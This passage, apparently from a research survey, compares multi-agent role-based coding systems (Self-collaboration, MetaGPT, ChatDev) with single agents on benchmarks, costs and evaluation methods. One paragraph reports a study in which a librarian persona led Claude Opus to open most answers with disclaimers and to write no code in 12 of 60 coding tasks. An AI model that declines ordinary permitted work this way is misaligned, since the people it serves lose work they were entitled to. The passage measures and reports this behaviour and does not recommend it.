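Later work has varied the training method. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model can correct any faulty program in a single turn, so it rewards each revision separately and trains a second model to score the results. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to conversations with test feedback.

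*ExecCritic* (2026) applies this kind of training to repairing existing software. The agent first proposes a change, then gets up to five rounds to revise it, each with up to 40 turns. It sees the result of one test that the original code fails and a correct fix passes, but not the test's source code. If the test still fails after the last round, the system submits the latest version, as Self-collaboration did in 2023. A change that is right before any feedback earns a larger reward than one that needs revision, so that the agent learns to use the loop without getting worse at first attempts.

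## What separate roles and separate agents add, and what they cost

Most 2023 papers compared a whole team with a single prompt, but the two differ in at least four ways. A team takes more steps, such as planning before coding and reviewing afterwards. Each step has a role label telling the model to act as, for example, an analyst or a tester. Each role usually has its own conversation, which may contain only part of the work. A team also uses more computation. If the steps matter most, a single agent that follows them should do about as well as the team, and most later evidence on short functions suggests that it does.

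### Adding and removing whole roles

Dong and colleagues ran Self-collaboration with and without its analyst and tester, using either the full prompt, which includes the function's name, inputs and examples, or the description alone. The table shows pass@1 percentages with GPT-3.5.

| Benchmark and prompt | One agent | With analyst | With tester | With both | Analyst's share | Tester's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
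| HumanEval, description | 45.1 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 8 | 10 |
| HumanEval, full prompt | 57.3 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 15 | 2 |
| MBPP, description | 47.5 | 54.8 | 64.9 | 55.5 | −1 | 9 |
| MBPP, full prompt | 52.2 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 9 | 7 |

The last two columns show each of the two roles' share of the team's gain, in rounded percentage points. In the first row, the analyst adds 9.8 points when it joins the coder alone and 6.7 when it joins the coder and the tester, so its average contribution is about 8. The two roles' averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the whole gain.

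The value of a role depends heavily on the task and the prompt. With the full HumanEval prompt, the analyst provides nearly all of the gain, and adding a tester to the analyst and coder raises the score by less than one point. On MBPP with only the description, adding the analyst to the coder and tester lowers the score by 9.4 points, or about 40 problems. Dong and colleagues attribute this to some MBPP tasks having unusual inputs and outputs, while the analyst's plan follows normal human habits. If GPT-3.5 had seen part of MBPP in training, as they suspected, a plan might also lead the model away from a solution it has memorized.

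They also tried a team based on pair programming, in which a "driver" writes and explains the code and an "observer" reviews it. This team scored 57.4 percent on HumanEval from the description alone, almost the same score as the coder and tester. Job titles do not seem to matter much when the work is so similar.

MetaGPT's designers tested its roles on only two tasks. They rated how well each program ran from 1 (not working) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed.

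| Roles | Rating | Corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer and product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did far better than the engineer alone and cost only about 50% more. But the average covers just two tasks, so a single program that improves from 2 to 4 raises it by a whole point. Adding an architect also adds a design document and another model call, so the result doesn't show whether the architect helped or whether writing a design first did. A better control would be one agent that writes all the same documents.

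*Agents that Matter*, a larger study from 2026, has the same limitation. It reports Shapley values for the members of several kinds of team, and removing an agent reduced success in 91 percent of the cases. On LiveCodeBench, removing the coder lowered success by more than 60 percentage points in two of the team structures, which is unsurprising because the team needs an agent to write the program. A team with three roles can depend on all of them and still do no better than one agent that does all three jobs.

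### The role label

Dong and colleagues tested the role label more directly by removing the role-playing from the instructions but keeping the duties, so the model still planned, coded, tested and repaired. Without role-play, it solved 60.0 percent of HumanEval problems from the description alone, compared with 64.4 percent with role-play. A third version, with worked examples instead of roles, solved 58.1 percent. Its prompts were about 14 times as long as the plain instructions, which may have made the relevant information harder to find.

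The coder alone had scored 45.1 percent, so the extra steps seem to account for about 15 points and the role label for about 4. These figures are approximate because the role-play test left out the four problems that served as examples. On the remaining 160 problems, the label's advantage is seven problems. This could be chance, depending on how many problems role-play fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed 15 and broke 8, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

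Dong and colleagues suggest that a role gives the model a specific context, which narrows the range of likely answers and brings out abilities it already has. This is plausible, but a clear description of the job could provide the same context without a role.

ChatDev's designers found a much larger effect. When they removed the roles from all the agents' system prompts, the quality score, which combines completeness, executability and consistency with the request, fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212. It fell slightly less, to 0.2512, when they kept the roles but stopped after the first version of the code, without any completion, review or testing.

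But this text contained more than job titles. It included an instruction for the programmer to "prefer GUI design", meaning programs with windows and buttons. Without it, the programmer wrote command-line programs. This is a product requirement, which a user could add to the request for a single agent. The text also included an instruction for the reviewer to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's feedback became vague. Removing the review instruction may have done more harm than removing the GUI preference, because the share of programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 percent even though command-line programs are usually easier to get running. The experiment shows that the contents of a role prompt can matter a great deal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of calling a model a "programmer".

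Few other early studies separated these effects. *Principled Personas* (2025) includes a review of work that used personas to improve performance, such as the papers on Self-collaboration, MetaGPT and ChatDev. The review found that most of this work did not distinguish relevant from irrelevant persona details or measure what each detail contributed.

In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) tested personas and four other prompt techniques using 7,072 prompts. In the 2024 version of the paper, the best and worst prompts differed by only about 10 percentage points in pass@1, and the researchers concluded that current models do not need much prompt engineering for single functions. They still expected personas to help in more complex systems and cited Self-collaboration as evidence. However, most of Self-collaboration's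 gain remained when Dong and colleagues removed the personas.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested personas on much newer models in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*. They gave 12 coding tasks to Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with no persona, one of two engineer personas, or a research librarian persona, and ran each combination five times, for 480 answers in total. With the minimalist engineer persona, Claude Opus wrote 30 percent less, and with the thorough one it wrote more, but neither made it correct more often. With the librarian persona, it opened 55 of its 60 answers with in-character disclaimers, and in 12 of them it wrote no code. Mean correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67, and the missing programs could explain most of that drop.

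 The effects also differed between the two models, so a role prompt written for one model may work differently on another.

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported on research in which expert personas improved writing and safety behaviour but lowered performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers suggest that the extra instructions interfere with abilities the model gained in its initial training. These studies tested single prompts, so roles could still help in a team, but the results give little reason to expect a large benefit from the role label alone.

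### One agent that follows the whole workflow

A single agent can also take each role in turn within one conversation. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, give a simple argument that this need not change the result when all the agents use the same model. At step t, the next message comes from

m_t ~ b(· | p_i, h_(t−1))

where b is the model, p_i is the instruction for the role whose turn it is, and h_(t−1) is the history so far. If a single agent receives the same instruction and the same history, it has the same probability of writing each possible message. The histories therefore match after the first step, then after the second, and so on to the end. The argument assumes that tools return the same results for the same inputs, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and that both versions pick tokens in the same way.

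The result is almost self-evident, but it shows where a real difference must come from. Separate agents can matter if they see different text or use different models, but calling them separate is not enough.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives similar conditions for replacing a team with one agent that has a set of "skills", each containing the instructions for one former role. The agents must share their whole history, use the same model and be able to take turns without losing information. Pipelines and loops between a writer and a critic can meet these conditions, but teams cannot if their members hold private information, have opposing goals or produce independent samples in parallel.

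Self-collaboration comes close to meeting the conditions because its agents share a blackboard. MetaGPT and ChatDev both hide part of the history from their agents, MetaGPT through subscriptions and ChatDev by passing on only finished solutions. AgentCoder hides the code from its test designer so that the code doesn't bias the tests. A single agent could get the same protection without a separate tester role by writing its tests in a fresh conversation.

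Xu and colleagues tested their argument on workflows that a language model had designed through repeated trials. They used an existing search method, AFlow, and their own, OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions. They ran each workflow both with separate agents and in one conversation. The table gives pass@1 in percent and the cost of the model calls, all with GPT-4o mini. In MultiPersona, a model works through a task by taking on several personas.

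| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | Cost, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89.1 | 72.6 | – | – |
| MultiPersona | 89.1 | 73.3 | $0.099 | $0.226 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1 | 78.8 | $0.198 | $0.393 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1 | 78.8 | $0.198 | $0.283 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6 | 81.1 | $0.026 | $0.070 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | 81.4 | $0.020 | $0.063 |

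Separate conversations brought no benefit here. The workflow itself raised scores over a plain request by 3.0 points on HumanEval (about five problems) and 8.8 on MBPP. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the search tried its candidates on a fifth of each benchmark's problems, while the plain request was not tuned. More computation did not reliably help. AFlow's workflow cost about ten times as much on HumanEval as OneFlow's in one conversation, and scored slightly lower. Sampling five answers and taking the most consistent one gave 89.8 percent on HumanEval and 71.9 on MBPP, about the same as a plain request.

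A single conversation should need less computation than separate agents because the system can reuse the model's intermediate results for earlier text, which it stores in a KV cache. With separate agents and no shared cache, the computation is proportional to the sum of L_t + g_t over all steps, where L_t is the length of the visible text and g_t is the number of new tokens the model writes. With a cache, the model processes only the newly added text, ΔL_t, so each step contributes ΔL_t + g_t instead. If a request has 500 tokens and each step adds 300, three separate agents would read 500, 800 and 1,100 tokens, or 2,400 in total, while a single conversation would read 1,100.

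The savings in the table are partly theoretical, because Xu and colleagues could not control the cache of GPT-4o mini and estimated the cost with an ideal cache from the final conversation. They also measured an open model, Qwen-3 8B, on HumanEval. Running AFlow's workflow in one conversation raised the score from 86.8 to 90.5 percent and took about the same time. For OneFlow, the score barely changed (87.0 to 87.4 percent), but the average time per problem rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds and the number of problems solved per second fell by about 30 percent. The longer history and answers offset the benefit of the cache.

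Replacing separate agents with a single conversation can also lower accuracy. When AFlow was run this way with GPT-4o mini, its score on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, fell from 72.1 to 68.4. The separate agents may have done better because each received less irrelevant text.

A team of different models is harder for one agent to imitate, and it could in principle avoid having a coder and tester that make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues tried one such team, which combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku in a workflow designed by AFlow. It scored 87.0 percent on HumanEval, below AFlow's workflows with either model alone (90.1 and 90.8 percent). On MBPP it scored 80.0 percent, between the two single-model workflows. Xu and colleagues call this a pilot study and expect that a well-designed mixture could do better, for instance by sending only the hard tasks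 to a stronger model.

Li's experiment went further and replaced a team of a coder, a critic and a refiner with a single model call, using one prompt with a section for each job. On HumanEval, the average number of tokens fell from 1,400 to 749 and the time from 7.2 to 3.0 seconds. Both versions scored 100 percent, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it was correct. The mathematics and question-answering tests did measure accuracy, and the single agent scored two points lower than the team in mathematics and four points higher in question answering.

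Merging roles into one agent may become harder when there are many of them. When Li asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the right skill from a list, accuracy stayed above 90 percent with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20 percent with 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. A fixed-role pipeline has few roles and sets their order, so a single agent that follows it does not have to choose between them.

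### Teams compared under the same conditions

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the prompts, data and grading often differ. For *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 methods in one program and gave them the same inputs and evaluation. Their main comparison covers general-purpose agent teams, not the simulated software companies of 2023, but it includes the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows some of the results in percent.

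| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | Llama 3.3 70B, MBPP | Qwen2.5 72B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5 72B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.4 | 67.9 | 88.4 | 76.5 |
| Single model, step-by-step reasoning | 85.4 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 75.8 |
| AgentVerse | 87.8 | 71.3 | 86.6 | 77.6 |
| Debate | 84.8 | 69.7 | 90.2 | 77.6 |
| AutoGen | 51.2 | 62.9 | 75.6 | 54.9 |

AgentVerse, which recruits a group of expert agents for each task, was the best of these methods with Llama. With Qwen, it scored lower on HumanEval than the single model, and a single model that reasoned step by step did best. AutoGen's conversation between two agents did worse than the single model in every column. In the AgentCoder paper, AgentVerse with GPT-4 scored 89.0 percent on HumanEval, against 67.6 for GPT-4 alone. That large advantage from 2023 had shrunk to a difference of about two points in either direction.

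The value of step-by-step reasoning has changed too. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, adding "Let's think step by step" to the full HumanEval prompt lowered GPT-3.5's score from 57.3 to 44.6 percent. Extra steps therefore help only when they suit the model and the task.

Huang, Ye and colleagues also compared two agent teams made for coding, MapCoder and EvoMAC. EvoMAC did best with GPT-4o mini and MapCoder with Llama. The researchers suspect this is because EvoMAC's developers tuned its prompts mainly on GPT-4o mini. A team has several prompts to tune, and its lead may partly reflect how much work went into them.

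Teams also need their members to produce output in the expected form. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than half of AgentVerse's failures on a mathematics benchmark came from formatting errors, which often occurred before the agents could give an answer. Larger teams also do not reliably do better. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, which tested tasks outside coding, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy with capable models rose and then fell as they added copies of the same model, even when they held prompt length constant.

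### Tokens, time and money

The ChatDev paper compares ChatDev's costs with those of MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. All three used GPT-3.5, and the figures are averages per program.

| System | Tokens | Seconds | Lines of code | Tokens per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 7,183 | 16 | 70 | 102 |
| ChatDev | 22,949 | 148 | 144 | 159 |
| MetaGPT | 29,279 | 154 | 153 | 191 |

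The teams used three to four times as many tokens as the single agent and took nearly ten times as long. They wrote about twice as much code, but this explains only part of the extra tokens, because they also used more tokens per line.

MetaGPT's designers ran their own comparison on seven programs and got a different ranking, with ChatDev using 249 tokens per line of code and MetaGPT 124. Each team found its own system more economical. Lines of code are a questionable measure, since a longer program is not necessarily better. ChatDev's designers observed that the agents often added features nobody had requested, such as a graphical interface or harder game levels. Some users would welcome these additions, but others would have to pay for them and then remove them.

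Huang and colleagues designed AgentCoder partly to reduce such token use, with three agents instead of MetaGPT's five or ChatDev's seven. They report the following token totals, in thousands.

| System | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| MetaGPT | 138.2 | 206.5 |
| AgentVerse | 149.2 | 193.6 |
| ChatDev | 183.7 | 259.3 |

By this count, ChatDev used more than three times as many tokens as AgentCoder on HumanEval. The ratios between the systems are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, which are hard to interpret. If AgentCoder's 56.9 thousand tokens covered all 164 problems, it used about 350 per problem, compared with 1,400 for Li's three-agent team. That seems too few for a program, a set of tests and several repairs. If the figures are averages per problem, ChatDev used eight times as many tokens for one short function as its designers measured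 for a whole program.

The abstract of the AgentCoder paper also combines results from two competitors into one state-of-the-art baseline, which scores 90.2 percent on HumanEval and uses 138.2 thousand tokens. The score is from Self-collaboration, and the token count is from MetaGPT, which scored 85.9 percent.

The early designers thought the extra cost was worth it. Dong and colleagues compared it with the salaries of human developers, and ChatDev's designers argued that the benefits of a team outweighed short-term concerns about time and money. These are good arguments for automating some of the work, but a single agent also avoids the salaries. To justify a team, its designers would have to show that it does better than one agent with the same budget. Researchers have since made that comparison on real repositories.

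## Why the benchmarks centred on generating code

The first designers of role-based teams wanted to automate large software projects, but they tested their teams mostly on functions a few lines long. The same mismatch appears in the wider field. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 academic and industry publications. Among them, handling complex tasks is the second most common reason for using several agents, but HumanEval is by far the most common benchmark.

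### The convenience of short functions

Each HumanEval or MBPP problem includes a description meant to cover the whole task and tests that define what counts as correct. A script can therefore do all the grading, and nobody has to question a customer or read the code.

Whole programs take far more time and computation to test. Qian and colleagues collected 1,200 requests for such programs. At its average speed and token use, ChatDev would need about 49 hours and 27.5 million tokens to process them one after another. If a person then spent ten minutes trying out each program, the grading would take another 200 hours.

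A familiar benchmark also lets researchers reuse other people's results. Hong and colleagues took the scores of several competing models from the Self-collaboration paper instead of rerunning them. This saves work but doesn't guarantee equal conditions, since Hong and colleagues slightly changed some of the HumanEval and MBPP prompts to get answers in the right format.

*Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes the focus on code to its well-defined rules and to large public datasets such as MBPP, which make it easier to build and evaluate systems that write code.

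### What the literature reviews count

Cai and colleagues sorted 106 papers on multi-agent systems by the software task each system addresses, counting each paper once. Most of the papers were available by November 2024.

| Task | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code generation | 49 |
| End-to-end development | 11 |
| Fault localisation (finding the code that causes a failure) | 10 |
| End-to-end maintenance | 9 |
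| Program repair | 8 |
| Testing | 7 |
| Code review | 6 |
| Requirements | 4 |
| Code translation | 1 |
| Release management | 1 |

Fault localisation, repair and end-to-end maintenance together make up 27 papers, about a quarter of the total, which is more than the focus on code might suggest. These tasks share some of the advantages of short functions, because an old bug often comes with a known fix and a test that exposes it. Only four papers cover requirements work. Software design has no category of its own, although systems such as MetaGPT, which count as end-to-end development, include a design step.

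The review by He and colleagues describes only three systems for requirements. In Elicitron, agents play users who try out an imagined product and report what they need from it. MARE has five agents that collect, model, check and document requirements. In the third system, agents acting as a product owner, a developer, a tester and a manager write user stories and rank them by priority. All three systems produce documents, and no test suite can establish whether a list of requirements matches what people want. The review's search terms did not cover design, so it is a poor guide to how much design research existed.

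Of the 114 publications that Rasheed and colleagues reviewed, 52 used at least one benchmark, and together these used 37 different benchmarks. HumanEval appears in 29 and MBPP in 18, compared with six for SWE-bench. According to the review's lists, every publication that used MBPP also used HumanEval, and only eight used any repository-level benchmark. Benchmarks that test short functions therefore dominated even within code generation. The counts can't show that researchers neglected requirements or design, because the review included only work on code generation.

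### ChatDev's 1,200 requests and quality score

Some designers did try to grade whole programs. Qian and colleagues found no public collection of requests for testing agents that develop software, so they made one, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). They started from descriptions of existing software, had a language model write more, and refined the results with human help. The 1,200 requests cover education, work, life, games and creative software, in 40 subcategories of 30 requests each.

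SRDD has no tests to go with the requests. Qian and colleagues argue that pass@k doesn't suit whole programs because it is often impractical to write tests for software with complicated interfaces, frequent user input or unpredictable responses. They measured three other properties instead:

- Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code.
- Executability is the share of programs that compile and run directly.
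- Consistency compares the meaning of the request with that of the code.

For consistency, a model converts the request and the code into two lists of numbers, a and b, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, which the cosine of the angle between them measures:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The researchers removed comments from the code first, since a comment could simply repeat the request.

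The quality score is the product of the three measures. For ChatDev, this gives

0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953

All the systems in the comparison used GPT-3.5.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 0.5022 | 0.3583 | 0.7887 | 0.1419 |
| MetaGPT | 0.4834 | 0.4145 | 0.7601 | 0.1523 |
| ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

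ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, and executability accounts for most of the gap. The score is the product of three measures, and ChatDev leads by a factor of 2.12 on executability, 1.16 on completeness and 1.06 on consistency. If ChatDev's programs had run only as often as MetaGPT's, its quality score would have been 0.186, not far above MetaGPT's 0.1523. Multiplying the measures also makes the gap look larger. Qian and colleagues note that averaging them gives similar trends, but ChatDev's average would be only 1.35 times MetaGPT's.

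Of the three measures, only consistency depends on the request, and its scores barely differ between the systems. A calculator that opens normally but adds incorrectly could score well on all three. Qian and colleagues themselves observed that vague requests led to very basic programs, and that agents building information management systems might use fixed placeholder values instead of connecting to a database. Such a program can still run. They considered the technology more suitable for prototypes than for complex real applications.

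The score also doesn't measure how many programs were both complete and able to run, because it multiplies averages over all programs. With 56 percent complete and 88 percent running, between 44 and 56 percent of ChatDev's programs must have been both. For MetaGPT, the range is 0 to 41 percent, so on these data even ChatDev's minimum is higher than MetaGPT's maximum.

Qian and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare programs in pairs. People preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88 percent of comparisons and MetaGPT's in 8 percent. GPT-4 also favoured ChatDev, but by a smaller margin of 57 to 37.5 percent. People may have objected more strongly to programs that didn't start, which a model can overlook when it judges by reading code.

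### MetaGPT's seven tasks

Hong and colleagues made their own collection, SoftwareDev, with 70 tasks such as small games, image processing and data visualisation. They compared systems on seven of these tasks, chosen at random. People rated each program's executability from 1 (not working) to 4 (flawless), with 2 for a program that ran but was imperfect. MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25.

It is unclear how these averages arose. Seven whole-number ratings can't average 3.75 (the nearest possible values are 3.71 and 3.86), so either each program received several ratings, some ratings were fractional, or the number of programs wasn't seven.

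The next table sets the two papers side by side. Each paper puts its own system first.

| Measure | ChatDev, by Qian and colleagues | MetaGPT, by Qian and colleagues | ChatDev, by Hong and colleagues | MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 0.8800 (share that ran) | 0.4145 (share that ran) | 2.25 out of 4 | 3.75 out of 4 |
| Code files | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Lines of code | 144 | 153 | 78 | 251 |
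| Seconds per program | 148 | 154 | 762 | 541 |

### Why the rankings disagree

The different scales explain part of the reversal. Hong and colleagues' raters give a 2 to a program that runs but has faults, while Qian and colleagues count it as a full success. ChatDev could therefore average 2.25 even if all its programs ran, so its two results are compatible.

MetaGPT's two results are harder to reconcile. If a share p of its programs did not work and all the others were flawless, the average rating would be

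1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

An average of 3.75 then gives p = 1/12, so at most about 8 percent of the programs failed to work. Qian and colleagues report that 59 percent of MetaGPT's programs did not run.

Manual correction may be one reason, since Hong and colleagues also counted how often someone had to fix a program by hand. The definitions of the two measures don't specify whether the raters scored a program before or after these corrections. If they scored it afterwards, a program with one bad import could get a 4 from the raters but count as a failure for Qian and colleagues.

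The papers may also have tested different versions of the systems. If one of them used an early MetaGPT that did not yet run its own code, that would explain little of the gap, because removing that step barely lowered MetaGPT's rating in Hong and colleagues' tests. The setups seem to have differed more broadly, since ChatDev's programs were about half as long in Hong and colleagues' tests as in Qian and colleagues', while MetaGPT's were about 60 percent longer.

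The choice of model could have such an effect. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 for MetaGPT's results on HumanEval and MBPP. If they also used it for SoftwareDev, MetaGPT had a much stronger model there than in Qian and colleagues' comparison. MetaGPT's long, strictly formatted documents may also be harder for a model to write than ChatDev's short exchanges, in which case using GPT-3.5 would hurt MetaGPT more than ChatDev.

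The tasks differ too, and seven is a small sample. Each program has one rating, so changing a single rating could shift the average by up to 0.43 points. That is too little to close a gap of 1.5 points, but another seven tasks could easily give a gap of a different size. Each group also knew its own system best and had a reason to want it to win.

Neither ranking therefore reliably shows which system was better. In the AgileCoder paper, the two were only one point apart on HumanEval. A shared benchmark at least makes such numbers easier to compare, even if it covers only a small part of what these systems were built to do.

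### What the scores miss about the analyst

On all these benchmarks, the analyst gets credit only through the final code. The team scores nothing if the coder fails to implement a good plan, but gets full marks if the coder ignores a wrong plan and follows the original request.

Suppose that a program can pass only if the team has understood the request correctly. Then

P(pass) = P(right reading) × P(right code, given the right reading)

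The chance of interpreting a complete specification correctly might already be 0.98, so a perfect analyst could raise the pass rate by only about 2 percent of its current value through better understanding. If the chance for a vague request is 0.6, a perfect analyst could raise the pass rate by two thirds. But a benchmark of vague requests needs some way to decide which interpretation is correct.

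Benchmark designers have often avoided this problem by removing the vague tasks. Google's researchers edited unclear descriptions in MBPP, and for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI filtered out problem reports that lacked necessary details. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes many of the cases in which a human analyst would help most by asking a question.

The results of Self-collaboration are compatible with this argument, even though its analyst provided most of the team's gain on the full HumanEval prompt. The prompt already made clear what the function should do, so the analyst was mainly working out how to write it. Such planning can be valuable, and HumanEval measures its effect on the code, but the benchmark provides much less evidence about whether the same analyst could find out what a customer needs.

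Grading whole programs does not solve the problem either. Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after coding, completion, review and testing in turn to measure what each added, but every version included the design phase. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with and without its product manager, but judged only the finished program. A requirements document that misses the user's main need could still lead to a program that runs well and needs few corrections.

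### Grading the design itself

DevBench, released in 2024, was an early attempt to grade the stages of development separately. It is based on 22 code repositories and has tasks for software design, environment setup, implementation, acceptance testing and unit testing. This makes it possible to tell a poor design from a good design that the coder implemented badly. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, had great difficulty building working repositories.

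*SLR-Eval* (2026), from researchers at the University of Toronto, NVIDIA and other institutions, focuses on the specification. Its 58 tasks come from seven large open-source projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes. Before making a major change, a contributor to such a project publishes a proposal, often called a request for comments (RFC), and the maintainers discuss it until they agree on a design. The agent receives the first version of the proposal, the project's code and earlier RFCs. It must find the proposal's flaws and suggest revisions without seeing the discussion that followed.

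One task concerns a Kubernetes proposal for jobs that need several graphics processors (GPUs) at once. If two jobs each need four GPUs, the cluster has only four, and the scheduler gives two to each job, each waits forever for the other to release its share. The proposal was supposed to prevent this deadlock, but the scheduler would still assign GPUs one at a time and hold them while it waited for more, so the deadlock could still occur. An ordinary coding benchmark would give the agent this proposal as the specification and check whether the code follows it, so an agent could pass by implementing a design that doesn't work.

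The grading uses 1,726 criteria from the maintainers' discussions, which language models extracted and human researchers checked. Each criterion scores 1 if the agent's answer satisfies it, −1 if the answer contradicts it and 0 otherwise. More important criteria have more weight. For example, if an answer satisfies two criteria with weights 2 and 3 and misses one with weight 1, its score for that group is

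(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.833

Three language models judge each criterion three times, and the median verdict is used. In a check on 852 criteria, a single model verdict matched a human reviewer's 89.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6 percent).

The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1. For 35.6 percent of the criteria, no agent gave a satisfactory answer. Omissions made up 58 percent of the flaws in the proposals, but the agents found only 22.8 percent of them on average, the lowest rate for any kind of flaw. They were better at spotting contradictions and ambiguities. Even when an agent correctly identified a flaw, its revisions satisfied only 47 percent of the related criteria on average.

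These scores probably understate how useful the agents' reviews would be. An agent gets no credit for a valid objection that the maintainers did not raise, and a perfect score of 1 requires matching the combined judgement of, on average, 15 reviewers per discussion, so a single expert would probably also fall well short. The tasks start from a written proposal, so they don't test whether an agent can draw requirements out of a customer. Two other benchmarks from 2026, Ambig-SWE and ClarifyCodeBench, come closer to testing this by withholding details from a request and letting the agent question a simulated user.

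Most coding benchmarks still state the required behaviour in advance and check whether the agent achieves it. *SLR-Eval* examined 39 model releases by six leading developers between October 2025 and October 2026, and found that 24 of the 26 public coding benchmarks in the announcements and accompanying documents worked this way. Their tasks were much longer than those in HumanEval, but the agent still rarely had to question the specification.

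### Building whole systems from a specification

In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept complete specifications and automatic tests but made the programs much larger. Their 22 tasks include building readers for common file formats, parsers for programming languages and a solver for logic problems. They estimate that each task needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code and would take an experienced developer weeks or months, compared with roughly ten lines and a few minutes for a HumanEval problem.

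The agent receives the official standards, a task description and a tenth of the tests. It must write the program in MoonBit, a new language with little public code to copy from. It can submit its work repeatedly until it passes the hidden tests, with no budget limit. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved.

| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | Total (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
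| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The best of these models from late 2025 and early 2026 completed most of the systems, including five of the eight hard ones, and stronger models have appeared since. The programs that MetaGPT and ChatDev generated in 2023 averaged at most about 250 lines and often failed to run.

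The choice of score still affects the ranking. GPT-5.2-Codex solved one fewer hard task than GPT-5.3-Codex, but its programs passed a higher average share of the tests on those tasks (91.2 against 87.9 percent). GPT-5.2-Codex failed the logic solver task despite passing 4,305 of 4,312 tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost 17,000 lines for a Python parser that passed none of its 653 tests. A fault that stopped the whole program from building or starting would explain a score of zero.

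*SWE-AGI* requires more analysis than writing a short function does, because the agent must work through long standards and decide how to organise the code. But the standards are already authoritative, and the benchmark fixes the names and inputs of the public functions, which would be part of an architect's job in MetaGPT. On the hard tasks, the four agents spent between 41 and 65 percent of their recorded actions reading and inspecting code, mostly their own, and only 13 to 25 percent writing it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding a growing codebase had become the main bottleneck. Splitting the work among roles would help only if each role could do its part without reading most of the same code again.

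## Fixed pipelines and single agents on existing repositories

Most programming work changes existing software. A HumanEval problem specifies what to write and depends on no other code, whereas a bug report for a large project usually describes only what went wrong. The programmer first has to find the code responsible, and what they learn while searching can change the plan.

Suppose a web application has a birthday field that takes a day and a month but no year, and a user reports that it rejects 29 February. The field's code is in `fields.py`, but it passes the text to a helper function in `dates.py`, which calls Python's standard date parser. Without a year, the parser defaults to 1900, which was not a leap year, and raises an error. A special case in `fields.py` would satisfy the user, but everything else that calls the helper would still reject the date. A better fix is to make the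 helper default to a leap year such as 2000. But if the code for birthday reminders hides the year only when it is 1900, every reminder will now show "2000", so the programmer also has to change the reminder code, in a third file that the user's report gave no reason to check.

### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

SWE-bench tests work on existing repositories using 2,294 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change on the code-hosting site GitHub. The web framework Django supplies 850 of the issues and the mathematics library SymPy 386, together more than half (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

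For each task, the system receives the issue and the project's code from just before the human fix. It submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and tests that passed both before and after. The patch resolves the issue only if all these tests pass. In the birthday example, a new test would enter 29 February, and an existing test of the reminders might catch the stray "2000".

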